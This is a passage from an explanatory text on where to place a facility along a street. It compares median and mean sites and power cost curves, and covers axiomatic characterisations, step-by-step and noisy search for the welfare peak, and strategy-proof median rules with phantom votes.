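Placing the facility a distance of 1 from the mean therefore adds 5 to the total, and a distance of 2 adds 20. The 5 in front of the bracket is the number of residents, so this increase does not depend on how spread out their homes are.

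### Higher powers

The median and the mean belong to a family in which cost is distance to the power p, with p at least 1. The pull of a resident at distance d is then p·d^(p−1). For p = 3, the balance condition on the five-resident street is

(y − 1)² + (y − 2)² + (y − 3)² = (9 − y)² + (10 − y)²,

which simplifies to y² + 26y − 167 = 0 and gives y ≈ 5.33. The table shows the peaks for several powers and what each site means for the residents' distances.

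| Power p | Peak | Total distance | Total squared distance | Greatest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 16 | 90 | 7 |
| 1.5 | 4.36 | 17.36 | 72.08 | 5.64 |
| 2 | 5 | 18 | 70 | 5 |
| 3 | 5.33 | 18.33 | 70.55 | 4.67 |
| 4 | 5.43 | 18.43 | 70.91 | 4.57 |
| limit as p grows | 5.5 | 18.5 | 71.25 | 4.5 |

Moving the facility from 3 to 5 makes three residents walk 2 units farther each and two residents walk 2 units less each. Total distance rises by 2, and the longest walk falls by 2. From 5 to 5.5, each further unit of movement also adds one unit to the total and takes one unit off the longest walk.

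The limit of 5.5 is the midpoint between the outermost homes. From 5.5, the residents at 1 and 10 are both 4.5 away and those at 2 and 9 are both 3.5 away, so their pulls cancel for every p. The resident at 3 has no counterpart, so that resident's pull to the left keeps the peak below 5.5. But this pull is only (2.5/4.5)^(p−1) times as strong as that of a resident 4.5 away, and this ratio shrinks to zero as p grows.

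As p grows, the peak approaches the midpoint between the two outermost homes, however the homes are arranged. Let R be half the distance between those two homes. With the facility at the midpoint, nobody is farther than R from it, so the total cost for n residents is at most n·R^p. If the facility is a distance e from the midpoint, at least one resident has a cost of at least (R + e)^p. However small e is, this one cost exceeds n·R^p once p is large enough, so that site cannot be the peak.

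When the median is not unique, letting p fall towards 1 selects a single site. With homes at 1, 2, 3 and 9, every site from 2 to 3 ties under linear cost, but the peak approaches 25/9, or about 2.78, as p falls towards 1. At that point, the product of the distances to the two homes on the left equals the product of the distances to the two homes on the right.

Power costs have two interpretations, which call for different kinds of evidence. In the first, p describes the residents, and a walk twice as long is 2^p times as bad for the person who takes it. In the second, each resident's cost is distance, and the planner raises it to a power to give more weight to people with long walks. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye, 2013) uses the second interpretation, and Chan, Lin and Wang describe p as a setting between efficiency,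 at p = 1, and fairness, as p grows without limit. Both papers take the p-th root of the sum, which does not change the best site.

The site maximizes total welfare, as the sum of utilities, only under the first interpretation. A planner can measure how tiring long walks are, but no measurement can settle how much extra weight the worst-off resident should get. The two exponents multiply, so if residents' cost is squared distance and the planner squares that cost out of concern for fairness, p = 4 and the site is at 5.43. A planner who has already allowed for fatigue should not count it again as fairness.

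### When one resident moves

Suppose the resident at 10 moves to 4. Three residents still live to the right of 2 and two to the right of 3, so the median stays at 3. The mean falls from 5 to 3.8, a drop of one fifth of the 6 units the resident moved. Koenker explains that observations can move freely on either side of the median without changing it, as long as none crosses to the other side. If the resident at 10 moves to 0 instead, the resident crosses the median, which falls to 2.

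The median can shift more than the mean when one resident moves. If the resident at 3 moves to 8, the median also moves from 3 to 8, while the mean rises only from 5 to 6. On a street with a wide gap in the middle, the best site under linear costs can depend heavily on where one person lives.

For smooth costs, differentiating the balance condition shows how far the peak follows a small move by resident j:

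shift in peak ÷ shift in home = c″(dⱼ) / Σ c″(dᵢ),

where dᵢ is resident i's distance from the peak and c″ is the rate at which the slope of the cost changes. With power costs, c″(d) is proportional to d^(p−2). The table applies this to the residents at 3 and 10, with the values for p = 1 and for the limit worked out directly.

| Power p | Resident at 3 moves by a small amount | Resident at 10 moves by a small amount |
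|---|---|---|
| 1 | peak moves by the full amount | peak does not move |
| 1.5 | 0.29 of it | 0.14 of it |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| limit as p grows | 0 | 0.50 |

When p is below 2, residents near the facility have more influence on its location than distant ones, and when p is above 2 they have less. Everyone has the same influence only when p = 2, which corresponds to squared distance. This influence also matters when residents report where they live, because anyone who can shift the facility by moving can also do so by giving a false location.

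### Choosing the cost curve

The case for linear cost is that someone who walks at a steady speed takes twice as long to go twice as far. If every minute is worth the same to them, their cost is proportional to distance. Fuel costs and many fares also rise roughly in proportion to distance.

The assumption is weakest for long journeys. A tired walker may mind the last kilometre more than the first, and a resident with a free hour may not mind a ten-minute journey but can't spare ninety minutes. Feldman and Wilf suggest that the burden grows faster than distance when people are more sensitive to differences at long range, and give internet connection speed as a possible example. They also note that the point with the smallest total squared distance is the centre of mass in physics and is closely related to regression in statistics. These connections make squared distance convenient to use,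 but they are not evidence of how residents feel about distance.

The type of facility does not always determine where to put it. *Axiomatic Characterization of the Median and Antimedian Functions on Cocktail-Party Graphs* (Changat, Lekha and colleagues, 2014) models siting a fire station as minimizing the greatest distance, but offers both the median and the mean as models for a distribution centre. A planner placing a distribution centre on the five-resident street would therefore still have to choose between 3 and 5.

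The planner can narrow the choice of p by asking residents how many one-kilometre trips would be as much trouble as a single two-kilometre trip. If trouble adds up from trip to trip, an answer of two means p = 1, and an answer of four means p = 2. An answer of three gives p = log₂ 3, or about 1.58, and a peak near 4.53. Each resident compares only their own walks, so the planner must still assume that a given walk is equally bad for everyone.

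### Holzman's axioms and their rivals

Another way to choose is to start from principles about how the site should respond to the residents' homes. Holzman (1990), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Location on Networks*, proved that three axioms together force the planner to minimise total squared distance on any road network without loops. In Feldman and Wilf's summary, they are:

- Unanimity: if everyone lives at the same place, the facility goes there.
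- Lipschitz: the site responds continuously, with a limit on how far it can shift when one resident moves.
- Invariance: the site stays put if a resident moves to another home at the same distance from it and in the same direction.

On a single street, invariance holds automatically, because only one place lies at a given distance in a given direction. The limit in the Lipschitz axiom must therefore exclude most of the alternatives to the mean. A limit equal to the resident's move would not exclude the median, which satisfies unanimity and never moves farther than the resident who moved. To single out the mean among n residents, the limit must be exactly 1/n of the resident's move. A looser limit would also allow averages with slightly unequal weights. A tighter one would conflict with unanimity, which requires the facility to move the full distance when all the residents move together from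 one address to another.

That limit gives a short proof for a street. If all five residents live at 0, the facility is at 0. As they move one at a time to 1, 2, 3, 9 and 10, the facility shifts by at most a fifth of each move. The moves add up to 25, so it ends no farther right than 5. If everyone starts at 10 instead, the facility starts there too, and the moves to the same five homes again add up to 25. The facility therefore ends no farther left than 5, so it must be at 5.

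The argument leaves out how much residents mind walking. It rests on the principle that no resident should have more than an equal share of influence on the site, which is reasonable for a vote but has no necessary connection with welfare. If each resident's welfare falls linearly with distance, following this principle raises the total welfare loss from 16 to 18.

Mulder and Vohra (2006), in *Axiomatic characterization of the absolute median on cube-free median networks*, restate an earlier result that the median is the only rule satisfying three other axioms on networks without loops, when a rule may return several equally good sites. Anonymity means that the order in which the planner lists the residents makes no difference. Consistency means that if two groups considered separately share some best sites, those sites are the best ones for the combined group. Betweenness means that for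 two residents, every site between them is equally good.

The median and the mean both satisfy the other two conditions, but only the median satisfies betweenness. With residents at 0 and 10, a planner who accepts betweenness must regard a site at one resident's door as no worse than a site halfway. A planner who prefers the halfway site rejects the assumption that welfare falls linearly with distance. They disagree about whether saving a step for someone who walks 10 units is worth more than saving one for someone who walks 1, which the planner could ask residents directly.

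*An axiomatic characterization of some locations in trees* (1996) gives axioms for both the median and the squared-distance point, so people can argue for either on principle. Four axioms in *An Axiomatic Characterization of a Class of Locations in Tree Networks* lead to the class of sites that minimise a sum of strictly convex functions of distance. McMorris, Mulder and Ortega (2012), in *The ℓp-function on trees*, also use axioms to characterise the power family. Squared distance therefore has no special advantage in having axioms, since many other functions of distance have them too, and Changat and colleagues find the known axioms for the mean more complex than those for the median.

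*An Impossibility Result in Axiomatic Location Theory* shows that, on any road network with a loop, no rule for choosing the site can be Pareto optimal, treat residents equally, depend only on distances and also limit, even weakly, how far the site shifts when residents move. Around a ring road, a small change in where people live may therefore move the best site a long way.

A planner who is unsure whether cost is linear or squared can compromise by building at position 4. Total distance there is 17, about 6% above its minimum, and total squared distance is 75, about 7% above its minimum. Building at 3 would put total cost 29% above its minimum if cost is squared, and building at 5 would put it 12.5% above its minimum if cost is linear.

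## Searching for the peak step by step

The balance condition gives a simple formula for the peak when each resident's utility falls in proportion to distance or squared distance. For most other utility curves, such as one that falls with distance to the power 1.5, the planner has to try one site after another. When total welfare has a single peak, as it does whenever all residents have concave utilities, each trial rules out part of the street, so a handful of trials is enough.

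### What one comparison rules out

Suppose total welfare is lower at site a than at site b, which is farther to the right. The peak can't be to the left of a, because total welfare would then fall from a to b, so the planner can discard everything to the left of a. If total welfare is lower at b, the planner can discard everything to the right of b instead. The paper *Fibonacci Search* adds that the remaining stretch again has a single peak, so the planner can repeat the comparison there.

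The slope of total welfare at a single site y gives the same information. If total welfare rises to the right at y, the peak is to the right of y.

### Bisection on the slope

A planner who knows the home locations and the cost curve can calculate the slope at any point by adding up the residents' pulls. *Bisection* then works as follows.

1. Start with a stretch that contains the peak, such as the one between the outermost homes.
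2. Add up the pulls at its midpoint, counting pulls to the right as positive and pulls to the left as negative.
3. Keep the right half if the sum is positive and the left half if it is negative. If it is zero, the midpoint is a peak.
4. Repeat until the stretch is short enough.

Halving the search interval ten times narrows it from a length of 10 to just under 0.01. With five residents, the planner calculates 50 pulls, one per resident at each midpoint. If a midpoint falls exactly on a home where utility has a kink, the planner checks the slope on both sides.

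With squared costs, the first midpoint of the street from 0 to 10 is 5, which happens to be the peak. Starting from the outermost homes, at 1 and 10, gives a more typical search:

| Midpoint | Slope of total welfare | Stretch that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | −5 | 1 to 5.5 |
| 3.25 | 17.5 | 3.25 to 5.5 |
| 4.375 | 6.25 | 4.375 to 5.5 |
| 4.9375 | 0.625 | 4.9375 to 5.5 |

Halving has the best worst case if the planner uses only the sign of the slope. When utilities are concave, the size of the slope is also informative, and Orseau and Hutter (2023) use it in *Line Search for Convex Minimization* to discard more of the street at each step. At position 10, the total cost, measured as squared distance, is 195 and rises by 50 per unit. Because total cost is convex, its graph never drops below its tangent at position 10, so the cost is above 150 at every site beyond 9.1. The cost at position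 1 is 150, so the welfare peak is not beyond 9.1.

The next trial is halfway between 1 and 9.1, at 5.05, where total cost is 70.01. A similar line through position 1, where total cost falls by 40 per unit, now rules out every site below 3.00. One trial has narrowed the search to the stretch from 3.00 to 5.05, less than half the length that bisection leaves. The two lines also show that total cost is at least 69.0 everywhere, so the total at 5.05 is within about 1 of the minimum.

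In Orseau and Hutter's experiments, this method took 12 steps instead of 20 for a squared cost, and 19 instead of 37 for a cost that rises twice as steeply on one side as on the other.

### Golden-section search

Sometimes the planner can get totals but not slopes, for example from a traffic model that gives only the total travel time for each proposed site. Comparing two sites very close together shows which way welfare is rising, but halving the interval ten times this way takes 20 totals. *Golden-section search* narrows the interval at least as much with only 16, because it uses most totals more than once.

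The method places two trial sites symmetrically, at fractions 1 − r and r of the way along the stretch. If the right-hand site is worse, the planner discards everything beyond it, which leaves a stretch of length r with the other site still inside. That site can serve again if it is at the fraction r of the new stretch, which requires

1 − r = r², so r = (√5 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.618.

Each later step requires calculating total welfare at only one new site, the mirror image of the site already tested within the remaining stretch of street. Fifteen reductions narrow that stretch from 10 to about 0.007, while fourteen would leave 0.012.

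With squared costs and the same start from 1 to 10, the first steps are:

| Sites compared | Total costs | Stretch that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4.44 and 6.56 | 71.6 and 82.2 | 1 to 6.56 |
| 3.12 and 4.44 | 87.6 and 71.6 | 3.12 to 6.56 |
| 4.44 and 5.25 | 71.6 and 70.3 | 4.44 to 6.56 |
| 5.25 and 5.75 | 70.3 and 72.8 | 4.44 to 5.75 |

The method comes from the statistician Jack Kiefer's *Sequential Minimax Search for a Maximum* (1953), though he was mainly interested in a slightly different plan, in which the planner fixes the number of totals in advance. The best spacing then follows the Fibonacci numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on, where each number after the first two is the sum of the previous two. With four totals on a street of length 10, the first two sites are at 4 and 6, and the final stretch is just over 2 long. Kiefer proved that no other plan can guarantee a noticeably shorter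 final stretch.

When there are many totals, golden-section search leaves a stretch about 1.17 times as long as the Fibonacci plan does, but it lets the planner stop or continue at any point. The Fibonacci plan ends by comparing two sites right next to each other, so a planner who then wants one more step has no well-placed site to reuse.

### Searching the list of homes

When each resident's cost is proportional to distance, at least one peak is at somebody's home, so the planner can search the list of homes instead of the whole street. If the list is sorted, a running total of the residents' weights is enough. For long unsorted lists, Blum, Floyd and colleagues (1973), in *Time Bounds for Selection*, showed how to find the median without sorting everything:

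1. Divide the homes into small groups of equal size, sort each group and take its median.
2. Find the median m of those medians by the same method.
3. Compare m with the other homes to find its place in the full list.
4. If m is not the home sought, discard it along with every home on its wrong side, and repeat.

In groups of 21, half of the group medians are no greater than m, and each of those groups contains 11 homes no greater than its median. At least 11 of every 42 homes are therefore at or below m, and as many are at or above it, so each round leaves at most 31/42 of the list. Sorting a group of 21 takes at most 66 comparisons. The greatest number of comparisons for n homes, P(n), therefore satisfies

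P(n) ≤ (66/21)n + P(n/21) + n + P(31n/42).

The two shorter lists together contain less than four fifths as many homes as the original, so the work shrinks each round and totals at most about 19.3n comparisons. A refined version needs at most 5.4305n, but Blum and colleagues concede that the bookkeeping makes it impractical. Sorting a million homes takes at least about 18.5 comparisons per home in the worst case, so the simple version is guaranteed to need fewer comparisons than sorting only when the list has about two million homes or more.

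If the homes have weights, the planner finds the ordinary median and then adds up the weight on each side of it. If one side has more than half of the total weight, the planner continues searching there and carries forward the weight of the homes left behind. Each round halves the list, so the total work remains proportional to its original length.

In the earlier example where the resident at 10 counts three times, 4 of the total weight of 7 lies to the right of the median home at 3, so the search moves right and stops at 9.

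### Choosing from a short list of sites

Often only a few plots are for sale. If total welfare has a single peak, the planner needs to check only the nearest available plot on each side of it, because plots farther out on the same side are no better. The peak's position alone does not always determine which of the two, if either, is better.

Suppose cost equals distance and the permitted sites are at 1.5 and 4.6. The site at 1.5 is nearer to the peak at 3, but its total cost is 18.5, compared with 17.6 at 4.6. Total cost rises by 1 per unit from 3 to 4.6. It also rises by 1 per unit from 3 leftward to the home at 2, but by 3 per unit from there to 1.5.

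With squared costs, the site nearer the mean always has the lower total cost, because the total depends only on a site's distance from the mean. The total is 131.25 for the site at 1.5 and 70.8 for the site at 4.6.

A planner who does not know where the peak is can find it by bisecting the list of sites. Comparing two neighbouring sites in the middle shows which half contains the peak, so about ten comparisons are enough for a thousand sites.

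### Flat stretches and rounding

Kiefer assumed that the function rises strictly up to its peak and falls strictly after it. A level stretch away from the peak can mislead both methods. Suppose only the residents at 1, 2 and 3 remain, and each one's cost equals the distance to the facility up to 3 units and stays at 3 beyond that. Total cost is then 9 at every site from 6 to 10. The slope at 8 is zero, so a planner using bisection would stop there, although total cost at 2 is only 2. Sites 7 and 8 tie, so a planner comparing them would wrongly conclude that the peak lies between them.

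Concave total welfare has no flat stretches below its maximum, because any site where its slope is zero is a best site. A flat stretch at the maximum isn't a problem for the search, since the search can stop at any site on it.

Rounding makes a smooth peak hard to locate precisely, because total welfare hardly changes near it. With squared costs, moving the facility a distance e from the peak lowers total welfare by only 5e². If the planner's totals are accurate only to within about 0.1, sites up to roughly 0.14 from the peak look just as good. The last few steps of a golden-section search that narrows the stretch to 0.01 would then depend on rounding errors. The loss of welfare is negligible, but the planner should not claim to know the peak to two decimal places. Calculating the slope from the homes' positions avoids most of the problem, because the slope changes by 10 per unit even at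 the peak.

### Noisy estimates of welfare

Larger errors arise when the planner has to estimate welfare by trial, for example by parking a mobile library at a site for a week and surveying residents. One wrong comparison can then lead the planner to discard the section of the line that contains the peak, and later steps don't return to it.

The fourth golden-section comparison in the table is between 5.25 and 5.75, where the true totals differ by 2.5. If each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2, comparing one estimate from each site ranks the sites wrongly almost one time in five. The planner would then discard everything below 5.25, including the peak at 5.

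If the planner misjudges which of two trial sites is better and discards the end containing the peak, concavity limits the loss. Total welfare falls at least as steeply between the two sites as between the peak and the nearer site. In golden-section search, the discarded end is about 1.62 times as long as the gap between the sites, so the mistake loses at most about 1.62 times the difference in welfare between them. Without concavity, the discarded end could contain a much higher peak.

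The simplest remedy is to repeat each reading and take the average. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) describes this approach for searches in which errors become more likely near the answer, as they do here because the slope approaches zero near the peak. To keep the total risk of error over ten halvings below 5%, the planner can allow a 0.5% risk at each. If slope readings have a standard deviation of 5, this takes about 7 readings at position 5.5, where the slope is −5, but about 425 at 4.9375, where it is 0.625. The planner does not know the slopes in advance, so to use this method they must decide how small a slope is worth detecting.

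Golden-section search can fail with noisy readings even if each site is measured many times. On the full street from 0 to 10 with squared costs, its first two sites are 3.82 and 6.18, which have the same total cost, so no number of noisy readings can show which is better. Combes and Proutière (2014), in *Unimodal Bandits without Smoothness*, proved more generally that for some single-peaked functions, no test that uses only two sites inside the stretch, even with readings at its ends, can be both reasonably reliable and likely to finish. In a *bandit* problem, each trial of an option gives a noisy reading of its value, and *unimodal* means single-peaked.

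Three inside sites solve the problem. If the peak is to the right of the middle site, the middle site is better than the left one, and if the peak is to the left, the middle site is better than the right one. Either way, there is a difference to detect. The textbook *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) turns this into a procedure for convex costs:

1. Place three sites a quarter, half and three quarters of the way along the stretch.
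2. Take readings at the three sites in turn and keep an average for each.
3. After each round of three, check whether the average cost at either outer site exceeds the one in the middle by at least √((6/t)·log(n/δ)), where t is the number of readings so far, n is the most the planner can take and δ is the accepted risk of error.
4. When one does, discard the quarter of the stretch beyond that site and start again.

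With probability at least 1 − δ, each cut keeps a best site and takes at most

3 + (96/Δ²)·log(n/δ)

readings, where Δ is the average amount by which total cost at the three sites exceeds the minimum. The constants assume that errors are on the scale of one unit of cost.

For the five residents with squared costs, the first three sites are 2.5, 5 and 7.5, and Δ is 20.8. With n equal to a million and a 5% risk, the limit is less than 7 readings. When the stretch is 1 unit long and centred on the peak, Δ is about 0.21 and the limit is about 37,000. Shortening the stretch by another factor of ten would multiply the main term by 10,000. These limits are cautious. According to the textbook, standard statistical tests usually need far fewer readings but give a weaker guarantee.

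Finding a site with nearly the best welfare takes far fewer readings than locating the peak precisely. Combes and Proutière's own method, which also uses three inside sites and cuts a quarter of the interval at a time, does not require concavity. For a broad class of single-peaked functions, its expected shortfall in welfare after T readings is at most proportional to √(log T / T). Halving this bound therefore takes a little more than four times as many readings.

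With a short list of permitted sites, the planner only has to establish that one site beats its neighbours. Poiani, Jourdan and colleagues (2024), in *Best-Arm Identification in Unimodal Bandits*, show that when the planner wants to be very sure, the number of readings depends mainly on how far the best site leads its immediate neighbours. The number of readings each neighbour adds is roughly proportional to one over the square of its gap. If the permitted sites are 1.5, 4.6 and 7 and cost equals distance, the site at 4.6 leads by 0.9 and 2.4, so ruling out 1.5 accounts for about seven times as many readings as ruling out 7.

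In the hardest case Poiani and colleagues consider, all K sites on the list are equally good except one, which is better by Δ. The planner has to try sites all along the list and needs at least K/(64Δ²) readings, averaged over the possible positions of the best site. This pattern cannot occur on a list of four or more sites if total welfare is concave.

A planner may instead have a fixed number of trial weeks. *Fixed Budget is No Harder Than Fixed Confidence in Best-Arm Identification* (Balagopalan, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the available readings equally among several attempts. The first attempt allows only a very low risk of error, each later one allows a higher risk, and the planner takes the answer from the first attempt that finishes. Apart from logarithmic factors, this needs no more readings than sampling until the planner is confident. Earlier guarantees for a fixed number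 of readings depended on the smallest difference between any two neighbouring sites, even if those sites were far from the peak.

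## Choosing a rule that gives residents no reason to misreport

If the planner has to ask residents where they live, the rule for choosing the site affects their answers. When all five residents answer honestly, the average rule puts the facility at 5. The resident at 3 can report 0 instead, which lowers the sum of the reports from 25 to 22 and moves the facility to 4.4. That shortens this resident's walk from 2 to 1.4. If the planner accepts any number, the resident can report −7 and bring the facility to 3.

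The other residents can do the same, because without a limit on reports, each can bring the facility to their own home whatever the others have reported. Two residents with different homes can't both succeed, so someone always has a reason to change their report. If the planner accepts only positions from 0 to 10, the residents at 1, 2 and 3 still gain by reporting 0, and the resident at 9 gains by reporting 10. Only the resident at 10 can't gain by misreporting.

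### Why lying does not help under the median rule

The median rule puts the facility at 3. The resident at 1 would like it farther left, but reporting 0 leaves the middle report at 3. This resident can move the facility only by reporting a position beyond 3, which moves it farther away. Reporting 8, for example, puts the facility at 8.

The general proof is similar. Let m be the site chosen when a resident who lives at x reports honestly, with the other reports held fixed.

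- If x = m, the resident already has the best possible site.
- If x < m, any report up to m leaves the middle report where it is. A report above m either leaves it there or moves it to the right, farther from x.
- If x > m, the same argument applies in the other direction.

The proof compares only sites on the same side of the resident's home, so it holds for any single-peaked preferences, including those of a resident whose welfare falls with the square root of distance. It also holds whether or not the other residents are honest.

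Groups cannot profit from lying either, because any group that moves the facility harms at least one of its own members. Suppose several residents coordinate their reports and move the site from m to somewhere farther right. The middle report can move right only if someone who lives at or to the left of m reports a position to the right of it. That person belongs to the group and is worse off at the new site.

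A group of residents could still gain by misreporting if its members can pay one another. Suppose each resident's cost equals their distance from the site. If the resident at 3 reported 9, the site would move from 3 to 9, costing that resident 6 and saving 6 each for the residents at 9 and 10. Those two could together pay the resident at 3 the equivalent of 8 units, leaving all three better off. The residents at 1 and 2 would lose 6 each, and total cost would rise from 16 to 22.

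In a large city, it is more important to prevent manipulation by groups than by individuals. In *Social Choice in Large Populations with Single-Peaked Preferences*, Hellwig (2021) studies a population so large that no single person can affect the outcome. Every rule that treats residents alike is then strategy-proof, even the average rule. But the residents of a district can still shift the average by exaggerating together.

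### The majority's choice

Comparing sites on one side of each home also proves Black's result that, when the number of residents is odd, the median home beats every other site in a majority vote. Everyone who lives at the median or to its left prefers the median to any site on its right, and these residents are a majority. The same argument with left and right swapped covers sites to the left of the median. On the five-resident street, position 3 beats 5 by three votes to two, with only the residents at 9 and 10 against, and it beats 2 by the same margin.

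The planner could put sites to the vote two at a time and keep the winner of each round. If 3 is on the ballot and residents vote for the site they prefer, 3 will win whatever the order of the votes. Economists call this the median voter theorem. Moulin (2017), in *One-dimensional mechanism design*, credits it to Black and to a 1961 paper by Michael Dummett and Robin Farquharson.

With an even number of residents, there are two middle homes. If the resident at 10 moves away, the others live at 1, 2, 3 and 9, and a vote between 2 and 3 is a tie. Building halfway, at 2.5, gives both middle residents a reason to lie, even though it looks fair. The resident at 3 can report 4, which makes the average of the two middle reports 3. The resident at 2 can report 1 and bring the average to 2.

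The planner can avoid this by announcing beforehand that the facility will always go at the lower of the two middle reports, or by tossing a coin between them. The planner can also add a fixed vote, say at 5. The five votes are then 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9, and their median is 3.

### What honesty costs in welfare

When each resident's loss equals their distance from the facility, the median rule gives residents no reason to misreport and maximizes total welfare. With other concave utilities, it usually doesn't maximize total welfare.

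No other strategy-proof rule can always select the peak for squared distance. That peak is the mean, so it moves right whenever a resident on the right moves farther out. If a rule always selected the mean of the reported locations, the resident at 9 would gain by reporting 10. A strategy-proof rule for a street must ignore how far residents live from the chosen site on either side, but squared-distance welfare depends on those distances.

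### Moulin's theorem and phantom votes

The fixed vote at 5 is a *phantom vote*, a position that the designer adds to the residents' reports before taking the median. Some rules depend only on the reported homes and treat all residents alike. Moulin proved in 1980 that such a rule is Pareto optimal, and strategy-proof for all single-peaked preferences, exactly when it selects the median of the n reports and n − 1 phantom votes. A designer who wants these properties can therefore choose only where to put the phantom votes.

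With five residents, the designer has four phantom votes to place:

| Phantom votes | Site in the example | What the rule does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 10, 10 | 3 | selects the ordinary median |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | selects the leftmost home |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | selects the second home from the left |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | selects 5 unless everyone lives on one side of it, and then the home nearest to 5 |
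| 2, 4, 6, 8 | 4 | moves the site right as more residents live towards that end |

In the earlier recycling depot example, the second home from the left was the welfare peak. So when costs are linear but differ by direction, the planner can again get honest reports and choose the best site. When costs are not linear, where to put the phantom votes depends on what the planner knows about the population, which a later section covers.

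All these rules are strategy-proof because a phantom vote has the same effect as another resident's report, and the proof for the median rule holds whatever the others report. They are Pareto optimal because n − 1 phantom votes can't outnumber n reports, so the site never lies beyond the outermost homes.

The harder part of the theorem is showing that no other rule works. The proof starts with one resident and holds everyone else's reports fixed. A site is reachable if some report by this resident would produce it. Suppose a and b are reachable, but the resident's home x lies between them and is not. An honest report must then produce some other site, say one to the left of x. Single-peaked preferences don't restrict how a resident compares sites on opposite sides of home, so someone living at x may prefer b to that site and would lie to get it. The rule depends only on reported homes, so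 it can't choose a different site for that person. Every site between two reachable sites must therefore be reachable too.

A resident who lives at 0 always wants the lowest site within reach, so an honest report of 0 must produce it. A report of 10 must likewise produce the highest. If these sites are a and b, the resident can reach everything from a to b and nothing else. A strategy-proof rule must then give the resident their own home if it lies in that stretch, and otherwise the nearer end. In symbols, the site is

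median(a, x, b).

The rule's response to one resident therefore depends only on what it does when that resident reports 0 or 10. The same applies to each of the others, so the whole rule follows from the cases in which everyone reports one end of the street or the other. Since the rule treats residents alike, all that matters in those cases is how many report 10. Let aₖ be the site when k residents report 10 and the rest report 0. The rule must then be

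median(x₁, …, xₙ, a₀, a₁, …, aₙ),

because this formula gives the right site in all the extreme cases and responds to each single report in the required way. If everyone lives at 0, Pareto optimality requires the facility to be at 0, so a₀ = 0. For the same reason, aₙ = 10. These two votes cancel, which leaves n − 1.

The proof also gives each phantom vote a practical meaning. With phantom votes at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the vote at 4 is where the facility would go if two residents lived at 10 and three at 0. A designer can choose all the phantom votes by deciding where the facility should go if one, two, three or four of the five residents lived at 10 and the rest at 0.

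Without Pareto optimality, the designer can choose all n + 1 votes. For example, setting a₀ = 2 and aₙ = 8 keeps the facility between 2 and 8 even if everyone lives at 10. *Mechanism Design without Money*, a set of lecture slides by Fotakis, replaces Pareto optimality with a condition that looks weaker, that every site must be possible. The two conditions are equivalent here because the formula can produce only sites from a₀ to aₙ.

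### Phantom votes as majority requirements

Residents who find phantom votes strange can reach the same site by a series of ordinary votes. Many European legislatures use successive voting, in which members vote on one option after another until one passes. In *Optimal Voting Rules*, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2014) show that setting a different majority requirement for each option in this procedure lets a designer reproduce any anonymous, strategy-proof rule that follows unanimous wishes.

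With phantom votes at 2, 4, 6 and 8, the planner would start at the left end of the street and ask the residents at each site whether to stop there. Stopping requires all five residents' votes at sites below 2, four votes from 2 up to 4, three from 4 up to 6, two from 6 up to 8, and one from 8 onward. At 2, only the residents at 1 and 2 would vote to stop, which is two votes short. At 3 there are three votes, which is one short. Three votes are enough at 4, so the planner would stop there.

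### Unequal residents and two-site votes

Some residents may deserve more influence than others, perhaps because they use the facility more. Moulin also described the rules that are possible without equal treatment. The designer assigns a fixed position p(S) to every group S of residents, and a larger group's position may not be higher than that of any smaller group within it. The site is then

the minimum, over all groups S, of the highest value among p(S) and the reports of S's members.

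Massó and Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *On Strategy-proofness and Symmetric Single-peakedness*, interpret these positions as a distribution of power. The members of S can keep the site at or below p(S) by all reporting positions below p(S), whatever the others do.

The weighted median is one of these rules. In the earlier example, where the resident at 10 counts three times, it assigns position 0 to every group with more than half the weight and position 10 to every other group. The residents at 1, 2, 3 and 9 have a combined weight of 4 out of 7, so together they can keep the facility from going above 9. No majority can keep it lower, so it goes to 9, the welfare peak. The planner must fix the weights before residents report their peaks, because residents who could raise their own weight through their reports would have a new reason to lie. Assigning position 0 to every group that includes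 one particular resident, and position 10 to every other group, makes that resident a dictator.

In *A Unified Approach to Strategy-Proofness for Single-Peaked Preferences*, Weymark (2011) derives the phantom-vote rules from this more general family. His results also hold when only some positions on the line are available. A planner with a few plots to choose from can therefore ask each resident for their favourite, take the median, and still expect honest answers.

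The theorem covers only rules that depend on reported homes, and other strategy-proof rules exist. Massó and Moreno de Barreda give the example of a majority vote between the two ends of the street. Nobody gains by voting for the end they like less, but the planner can't work out the votes from the homes alone, since a hill might make the resident at 3 prefer 10 to 0. The vote is not Pareto optimal, because it would put the facility at one end even if everyone lived at 5.

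### When only distance matters

On a flat street, the planner may be able to assume the 1-Euclidean preferences described earlier, under which everyone prefers the nearer of two sites. Massó and Moreno de Barreda call these preferences symmetric and find all the rules that are strategy-proof for them. This assumption leaves residents fewer possible reasons to lie, so more rules are strategy-proof.

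The additional rules are medians with jumps. Suppose a park covers the street between 2 and 8, and the planner can build at its edges but not inside it. The planner takes the median of the reported homes and, if that point is inside the park, builds at the nearer edge. In the example the median is 3, so the facility goes to 2.

This rule is strategy-proof if only distance matters. The resident at 3 is 1 away from the facility and would be worse off if a false report moved it to the other edge, which is 5 away. More generally, someone who lives to the left of the median can only move the median to the right by misreporting. This moves the facility across the park only if the median passes the middle of the park, at 5. In that case the median of the honest reports was to the left of 5, and this person lives farther left still, so the left edge was closer to them.

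If a steep hill separates 2 from 3, however, the resident at 3 may prefer 8 to 2. This resident could report 6, making the median 6 and moving the facility to 8. The planner would do better to ask residents for their favourite permitted site. The resident at 3 could then answer 8 honestly, and the median of 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10 would be 8.

When the median is exactly 5, both edges are equally near, and the planner may let the choice between them depend on where the other residents live. But the choice must never switch from the right edge to the left when residents move to the right, or someone could gain by lying. For three residents and the ordinary median, Massó and Moreno de Barreda count six acceptable ways to break this tie without favouring anyone.

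The planner can choose any closed set of permitted sites in advance, such as a few single plots and one long stretch. But if every site on the street is available and the rule must be anonymous and Pareto optimal, none of the additional rules qualifies, and only medians with n − 1 phantom votes remain. Learning that every resident's cost is exactly squared distance would therefore not help the planner reach the mean.

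### Using the average rule anyway

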